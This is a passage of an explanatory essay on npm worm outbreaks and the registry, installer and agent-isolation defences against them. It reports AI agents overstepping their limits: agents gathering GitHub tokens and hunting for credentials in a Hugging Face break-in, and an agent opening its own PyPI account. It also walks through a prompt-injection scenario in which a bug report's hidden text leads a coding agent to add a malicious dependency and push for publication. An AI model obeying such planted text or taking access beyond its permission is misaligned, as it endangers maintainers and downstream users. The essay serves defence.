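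Backups would reduce the harm further. Developers normally keep a project's full history on a service such as GitHub, and colleagues often have their own copies, so a developer whose laptop is wiped may lose only recent work and personal files. Cloud data is more exposed if the same credentials can delete both the data and its backups. Matsuoka adds that a restored backup may contain the hidden rule, which would let the attack start again.

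Differences between agents should also limit the damage, since AgentWorm's success depended heavily on the model and the security settings. But they help only if the payload needs a model to follow its instructions. Ordinary wiping code, like that in Shai-Hulud 2.0, works the same way whichever model the developer uses.

#### Whether attackers would want it

Attackers who steal credentials have good reason to stay unnoticed. The Trust Wallet thieves made their money a month after the outbreak, using credentials the company had evidently not replaced. If the worm had wiped Trust Wallet's machines in November, the company would probably have replaced those credentials. A CrowdStrike threat report (2026) describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 software dependencies in one day to collect credentials and get into cloud systems. Even the wipe in Shai-Hulud 2.0 mostly fits this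 motive, since it targeted machines whose tokens the worm couldn't use to spread or send out data.

This is probably the best explanation for the lack of mass destruction so far, but it is a weak basis for predicting what other attackers will do. *Destructive npm Packages Disguised as Utilities Enable Remote System Wipe* (Pandya, 2025) describes two packages built to delete a system's files on command. They weren't worms, but they show that some people publish malware on npm for sabotage. Aikido suspects that even the Shai-Hulud attackers want to send a message as well as make money.

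The source code of Mini Shai-Hulud has been public since 12 May 2026, so a saboteur no longer needs to write a worm from scratch. Datadog Security Labs describes the code as a modular toolkit, and that design should make it easier to replace the part that steals credentials with one that deletes files.

### Which premises the evidence tests

The npm worms have shown that malicious code can reach many unrelated companies before defenders contain it, and that attackers can keep control of some machines afterwards. They don't show whether a simultaneous wipe would work or how quickly the victims would recover. There is even less evidence that many agents would obey the same destructive instruction, because the one real attempt, at Amazon, failed before any agent could act on it. An agent-to-agent worm on a registry would also need several steps that nobody has demonstrated.

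A confirmed case in which one trigger destroyed data at several unrelated companies would greatly strengthen the argument that a worm could cause large, correlated damage, especially if backups also failed. So would an experiment in which agents running different models with ordinary settings carried out the same delayed instruction. It would also be useful to know how many of Mini Shai-Hulud's victims revoked a token before finding the trap, and what they lost.

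Evidence that capable agents can't get past independent barriers would suggest that a fast-spreading worm could do less damage. Matsuoka proposes testing whether they can by making one barrier absolute, such as keeping backups where no agent can reach them, and letting agents try to get around it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a small real-world version of that test. OpenAI's agents obtained GitHub tokens that let them change code, and tried to use Hugging Face's build system to find more credentials, but the company's security rules blocked them. The agents ran some destructive cloud commands only in a trial mode that changes nothing, so the incident didn't test whether Hugging Face could have stopped a real deletion.

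## Defences at the registry, the installing machine and the agent

Hugging Face's rules worked regardless of what the agents tried, and GitHub has been adding similar rules to npm since September 2025. The npm rules limit what a stolen token can do, what runs during an installation and how soon a new release reaches users. GitHub added most of them in 2026, so only a few outbreaks have tested them.

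| Defence | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day limit on tokens that can publish | November 2025 | Applies to everyone |
| End of classic tokens | 9 December 2025 | Applies to everyone |
| npm's own cooldown setting | February 2026 | Off until someone sets it |
| Staged publishing | 22 May 2026 | Optional |
| Block on install scripts | npm 12, 2026 | On by default |
| Dependabot's three-day cooldown | July 2026 | On by default |
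| Malware scan before release | Announced 28 July 2026 | Applies to every release |
| GitHub's firewall for build machines | Preview in July 2026 | Only logs traffic |

### Tokens that expire sooner

npm's original "classic" tokens lasted a long time and developers reused them widely, so attackers often stole them. Maintainers lost the ability to create new ones on 5 November 2025. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set 19 November as the date for revoking the rest, but the revocation slipped to 9 December. Their replacements, granular tokens, last at most 90 days if they can publish. They require 2FA by default, though maintainers can turn that off for automated builds.

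How much shorter token lifetimes help is debatable. *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the maintainer Jordan Harband questioned whether they would have prevented any real incident, because most attackers are rogue maintainers or use tokens they have only just stolen. The ChainDrop worm supports his argument. By August 2026 no npm token that could publish was more than 90 days old, but the worm still used stolen credentials to infect 433 packages, because it used each token as soon as it found it.

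Token expiry is more effective against attackers who store tokens for later. Shai-Hulud probably started with tokens from the nx theft three weeks earlier. A seven-day token would have expired by then, but a 90-day token might still have worked.

The rule also has drawbacks, mostly for people with many packages. Eric Cornelissen warned that developers who have to keep replacing tokens will create ones that cover everything they own, because that is quicker than listing the packages again. A worm that steals such a token can infect more packages, so frequent expiry could make each theft worse. *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Adam Jones, who pointed out that personal GitHub accounts can't share one secret among all their repositories. Someone with dozens of packages may have to replace the token in each repository separately.

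GitHub made some concessions. It first planned to limit all publishing tokens to seven days, but within days of asking for feedback it made seven days the default and 90 the maximum. After the December change, logins on developers' own machines lasted only two hours, and so many people struggled that npm extended them to twelve. In February 2026, npm added bulk registration for trusted publishing, which Jones had complained was missing.

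More broadly, GitHub recommends that automated builds use trusted publishing instead of tokens. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, would not recommend that for critical packages, partly because trusted publishing could not require a second factor at the moment of release.

### An approval step before a release goes public

Staged publishing adds that second factor. A build uploads the package to a queue, where nobody else can install it, and a maintainer then approves or rejects it. Uploading needs no second factor and works with any type of token, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) explains, so builds can still run unattended. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends restricting a project's trusted publishing to staging and approving releases from a trusted device.

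The way ChainDrop spread suggests that staged publishing would have helped a great deal, though no known outbreak has tested it directly. Elastic Security Labs found that the worm copied itself only with tokens that could publish without 2FA. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), those tokens will lose the right to publish directly around January 2027 and will only be able to read private packages and stage releases. Under that rule, ChainDrop's new versions of 141 packages would have stayed in a queue unless someone at ServiceTitan approved them.

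Staging might also have stopped the first release. The attacker apparently controlled Jared Wray's GitHub account, but approval happens on npm and requires Wray's second factor, so an unexpected version 6.0.0 of keyv would have waited in his queue.

An attacker who takes over the npm account itself could approve a release. In June 2026, GitHub began locking high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a 2FA recovery code. The account can't publish during that time, which delays the attacker and gives the real owner a chance to recover it.

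Since September 2026, an npm package can have several trusted publishing registrations. Each can stage releases by default, but can publish directly only if the maintainer allows it. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) warns that the registrations don't restrict one another. If a project limits its main workflow to staging but lets its test-release workflow publish directly, an attacker can use the test-release workflow to skip staging.

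The harder problem is that maintainers may approve packages without inspecting them. Gooding asked in January 2026 how approval would work for organizations with many packages. GitHub's answer so far is a batch option, which is still being rolled out. npm's *Staged publishing* explains that a maintainer can approve up to 100 package versions with a single 2FA check. Its instructions are to review each name, version and publisher, and to inspect the contents "as needed," but a maintainer with 80 packages in the queue is unlikely to open them all.

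A worm could exploit this by waiting for the maintainer's next genuine release. Bruant's patient worm of 2016 adds itself to that release, so it would arrive in the queue under a version number the maintainer expects.

Nicholas Zakas, who created ESLint, argues that npm has concentrated too much on credentials and should look for unusual releases instead, as credit card companies look for unusual payments. One of his suggestions is to let a package add an install script only in a new major version. That rule would have stopped nearly all of ChainDrop's copies, because the worm numbered them as bug fixes, but not keyv 6.0.0, which was a major version.

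### Installing without running scripts

npm 12 blocks install scripts by default and refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry. Elastic notes that the block covers the install script that started ChainDrop. Version 12 was already available when ChainDrop appeared, so the machines it infected through install scripts were presumably using older versions or other package managers, or had allowed the scripts.

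Blocking install scripts had no effect on an attack three weeks before ChainDrop. On 14 July 2026, an attacker released five poisoned versions of AsyncAPI packages in about ninety minutes, none of which had an install script. Microsoft (2026) reports that the malicious code instead ran when a program loaded the package. The code then downloaded a version of Miasma whose functions for stealing credentials and spreading were present but turned off.

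npm's staff had predicted in 2018 that attackers would do this. The block still lowers the number of infections somewhat, because a machine that downloads a package without loading it stays clean. It also forces the attacker to put code where a reviewer comparing two releases may notice it.

### Cooldowns

Dependabot is GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. Since July 2026 it has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it. Updates that fix a known security flaw are exempt, and projects can change the delay or turn it off, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

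The three-day cooldown is based on how quickly defenders usually remove malicious releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* (2026) cites a review of 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones. William Woodruff, who popularized the idea in November 2025, looked at ten attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. In the larger set of 41 releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the longest known case lasted two and a half days, which is shorter than the cooldown.

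All these samples include only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, so they overrepresent quick attacks. John Strand, quoted by ReversingLabs, gives the counterexample of XZ Utils, a compression tool whose attacker spent years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor. GitHub also says that a cooldown does little against code that lies dormant.

Making the cooldown a default probably mattered more than its exact length. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot during the setting's first ten months. Only 135, about 9 percent, turned it on. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool, so even interested maintainers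 often needed prompting. Most of the delays they chose were seven days, more than twice the new default.

Dependabot's cooldown covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, not a developer's own install commands or Backstage's test that builds a new application from the newest packages. npm's own setting covers both, but somebody has to turn it on. It also slows installation, because the release dates are in a much larger file that npm has to download for each package. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists similar settings in pnpm, Yarn and Bun for JavaScript and in pip, uv and Poetry for Python.

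The same survey found a weakness in how Dependabot measures the age of GitHub Actions, the reusable steps that projects add to their automated workflows. Dependabot uses the commit date instead of the release date. An attacker who falsifies the commit date, as Miasma did, could probably make a new release look old enough to pass.

#### Whether somebody else has to be the victim

The main objection to cooldowns is that they only work if other people don't use them. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* says that people without a cooldown become unpaid testers. They install the malicious release and get hacked, and the registry removes it before it reaches the people who waited. On this view, if everyone waited three days, malicious releases would be discovered three days later.

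In a Lobsters forum discussion of that essay, Woodruff replied that people who wait to install new releases rely on security companies, not victims, to find malware. These companies scan new releases constantly because finding malware first is good advertising. The record of npm worms mostly supports him. Automated monitoring flagged both ChainDrop and SANDWORM_MODE within minutes, without a victim's report. But npm took about an hour after the first ChainDrop alert to start removing packages, and a cooldown protects people during that kind of gap.

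The objection is stronger for malware that evades scanners. SANDWORM_MODE, for example, waits for days on a developer's machine before it spreads. If a scanner misses code that activates only on a real victim's machine, nobody may notice the code until victims install it, and a universal cooldown would only delay that.

Cooldowns also protect developers who don't use them, a benefit the essay leaves out. Fewer installs of new releases lower a worm's R, and if R falls below 1, the worm dies out before it reaches many of those developers.

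The essay proposes that the registry hold every release for a few days before anyone can install it. This would be fairer, since it would also protect a beginner who installs a package at the wrong moment. The operating system Debian similarly delays new packages by two to ten days before they reach its testing version. *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* makes the same complaint but proposes releasing each version to users gradually. Woodruff agrees that a queue at the registry is the more correct design, but he thinks it is much harder to achieve because the registry's staff would have to decide which urgent security fixes may skip it.

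### Limits on outgoing connections

A worm usually has to download part of its code and send out what it steals. Both are harder on a build machine that can reach only a short list of addresses. GitHub's firewall for its build machines could eventually enforce such a list, but the preview version only recorded outgoing traffic so that a project could look for anything unusual.

Blocking known bad addresses doesn't work well against ChainDrop. The worm looks up its server's current address in a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026) notes that the attackers can change that address with one transaction. Allowing connections only to approved addresses would work better, because an ordinary build has no reason to contact Ethereum.

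GitHub is hard to block because most builds need it. ChainDrop downloaded Bun from GitHub. If the worm can't reach Ethereum, it searches GitHub for a signed message containing a server address, and if that fails too, it posts the stolen data in a public repository. The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate* says that all of ChainDrop's traffic went to github.com, but Elastic saw the worm contact the attackers' own web addresses, so that can be true of only part of the attack.

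Connection limits also protect secrets better than they prevent replication. A build that can download packages from npm's registry can usually upload to it too, and the worm needs no other connection to publish a copy of itself.

### Scanning releases before anyone can install them

npm now scans each new version before making it available. The scan usually takes about five minutes, but can take 15 or more at busy times. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm then publishes the version, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. For a staged release, the approval button doesn't work until the scan has finished.

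OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes scanning before publication but questions how well the scanner will work. In April 2026 a GitHub engineer wrote that npm already scanned every version and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. Shai-Hulud's successors spread despite this scanning. GitHub has not published what share of malware the scanner catches or how often it blocks harmless packages. OpenSourceMalware also argues that npm can't promise a decision in five minutes and still have a person check everything. The option to hold doubtful packages partly answers this, since npm could block clear cases automatically and leave the rest for a person.

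The scanner soon failed to block the four September releases, which should have been easy to catch because they reused a file from the AntV attack. Corgea (2026) found from the registry's records that all four appeared within about a second of each other at 09:25 UTC on 7 September and stayed up until 13:50, almost four and a half hours. OpenSourceMalware had predicted that the scanner would at least catch exact copies of Shai-Hulud. In September 2025, npm had already blocked uploads containing known traces of the first worm.

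Eriksen, whose team found the packages, accepts that no scanner catches everything, but Woollacott reports that he thinks this one should have caught the file. The failure shows that the scanner can miss known malware, but not how often.

ChainDrop is weaker evidence against the scanner, even though it began a week after the announcement. The announcement gave no start date, so the scanner may not have been running yet. The worm's first copy also appeared three minutes after keyv 6.0.0, which is less time than a scan usually takes.

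#### What independent tests found

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* tested 11 detectors, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. It did not test npm's own scanner. Recall, the share of malicious packages that a detector caught, ranged from 44 to 99 percent. Precision, the share of a detector's warnings that were correct, ranged from 50 to almost 100 percent. IntelGuard, which is built on a language model, had the best combined score, at 96 percent. GuardDog, which uses conventional code analysis, scored 93 percent.

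Malicious packages are hard to detect mainly because they use the same functions as harmless ones. For example, a program that starts another program may be compiling a component or opening a back door. IntelGuard has its model compare each new package with reports about known malware. Another detector that used the same model but gave it only the code had a detection rate 49 percentage points lower.

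Malware that checked whether it was running in a test environment was the hardest to catch, and the detectors found only 52 percent of it on average. Detectors that learn from old examples also got worse over time. One fell from 87 percent to 39 percent between 2021 and 2023, because newer malware was simpler and looked more like ordinary code. The study found that attackers had not tried to hide the code in 80 percent of the malware, and attributed this to the lack of a compulsory scan before publication. Now that npm has such a scan, attackers have more reason to hide their code.

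These scores would also look worse on the real registry, where harmless releases far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 300 of a day's 30,000 releases were malicious. A scanner that catches 95 percent of malware and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless releases would stop 285 malicious releases and 297 harmless ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. GitHub's engineer gave the same reason for keeping a person involved, saying that even a 1 percent error rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day.

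### Separating an agent's work from the release

A coding agent can get around several of these defences by changing ordinary settings. The list of allowed install scripts and the cooldown are often stored in files that the agent can edit. If the agent runs under the developer's account, it may also be able to read the developer's tokens. It is safer to keep the important decisions out of the agent's control, so that security doesn't depend on whether it recognizes an attack.

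#### No publishing rights where the agent works

The agent can run under its own account or in a container that holds no npm login, no publishing token and no GitHub credential with broad permissions. It can still prepare a release by changing the code, updating the version number and writing the release notes. A person then approves the release from another device.

A physical security key is a better second factor than a six-digit code against an agent on the maintainer's computer, because the agent might be able to read the code from a file or an app but can't touch the key. GitHub no longer lets npm users set up code-based 2FA and is moving existing users to security keys and passkeys. These were meant to stop phishing but also help against an agent.

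#### Separate jobs for outsiders' text and for releases

An AsyncAPI workflow built a documentation preview from any outsider's proposed change, in a job that also had access to the project's secrets. Someone demonstrated the danger on 29 April 2026. A proposal made on 17 May would have moved the outsider's material into a separate job, but it was still under review when the attacker used the workflow on 14 July.

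Soon afterwards the attacker was pushing code as the project's bot, and the normal release workflow published it with valid provenance. Microsoft's summary says the workflow exposed the bot's token, but its detailed account says the logs don't prove how the attacker got it. Microsoft doesn't explain why GitHub's June change to its standard download tool didn't help, but a workflow tied to an exact older version of the tool would not have received the change.

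An agent that sorts bug reports needs the same separation, because everything it reads may come from an attacker. Cline's agent had access to almost no secrets, but it still endangered the release because its job shared a cache with the release job. The separation therefore has to cover caches and any files that pass between jobs.

Splitting the release into two jobs is also safer. The first installs the dependencies, runs the tests and builds the package. The second uploads the finished file without running any of it, and only this job can obtain a publishing identity. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop could read a running job's memory. Malware that did this in the first job, which runs other people's code, would find no publishing credential there. The split is less effective against tampering than against credential theft, because a poisoned dependency could still alter the package while the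 first job builds it.

#### Protected tags, branches and workflow files

An agent that is allowed to push to any branch may be able to start a release. AsyncAPI's bot could push to branches that published automatically, and the attacker only had to write a commit message that met the workflow's condition. A project can let its agent push to ordinary working branches and reserve release branches, tags and workflow files for people. Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects restrict who can start a workflow and which kinds of event can trigger one.

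The files that hold npm's script permissions and cooldown need similar protection, because a change to them may be a single line in a long list of edits. A package server can also impose a cooldown. gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, offers a version of its package list that leaves out anything less than 48 hours old. An agent that could reach only such a server couldn't shorten the cooldown by editing a file.

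#### Installing in a sandbox

An agent often has to install a package to find out whether it works. In a temporary container without credentials, a poisoned package can run but has no credentials to steal, and it disappears with the container. The same principle stopped AgentWorm in every trial. However, the agent's finished changes still have to leave the container, and they can contain something harmful.

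### One release from bug report to users

Suppose a maintainer with all these protections asks an agent to fix a bug in a popular library and prepare version 3.2.5. The bug report comes from an attacker, who has uploaded a small helper package to npm. The agent accepts a claim in the report's hidden text that the fix needs this package.

The agent installs the helper in its sandbox. The cooldown blocks new packages, but the attacker got past it by publishing the helper two weeks earlier. npm 12 doesn't run the helper's install script. The malicious code runs later, when the agent loads the helper to test the fix, and it searches the container for credentials and finds none.

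The text also includes an instruction to publish the fix immediately. The agent has no npm token, it can't create a release tag, and GitHub rejects its attempt to change the release workflow. A reckless agent that nobody had tricked would face the same obstacles if it decided publishing was part of its task. It might open its own npm account, as Claude Mythos 5 did on PyPI, but that account couldn't release a new version of the maintainer's library.

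So the agent proposes a change, which it is allowed to do. The bug fix is genuine and the tests pass, but the change also includes a new line that adds the helper as a dependency. A person can first stop the attack here, but the maintainer, who sees many such changes from the agent, reads the fix and skips the list of dependencies.

After the maintainer accepts the change, the release workflow builds the package and stages it. The attestation is genuine because the package does come from that commit. npm's scan finds nothing in version 3.2.5, whose own code is harmless. It scanned the helper two weeks earlier but missed the malicious part, which was new and well hidden.

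Version 3.2.5 is now in the queue with a dozen other updates. The maintainer expected it, recognizes the number and approves the whole batch with one touch of a security key. The touch proves that someone was present, but not that they looked at the new dependency, which a comparison with version 3.2.4 would have shown.

The release is now public, and the remaining protection is on the users' side. Dependabot won't propose it for three days. npm's cooldown, if enabled, applies to version 3.2.5 but not to the helper, which is already old enough to pass. Anyone who installs the new version straight away and loads it runs the attacker's code, this time perhaps on a machine that holds a publishing token. If that token can still publish without 2FA, the code can release a new infected package without anyone's approval.
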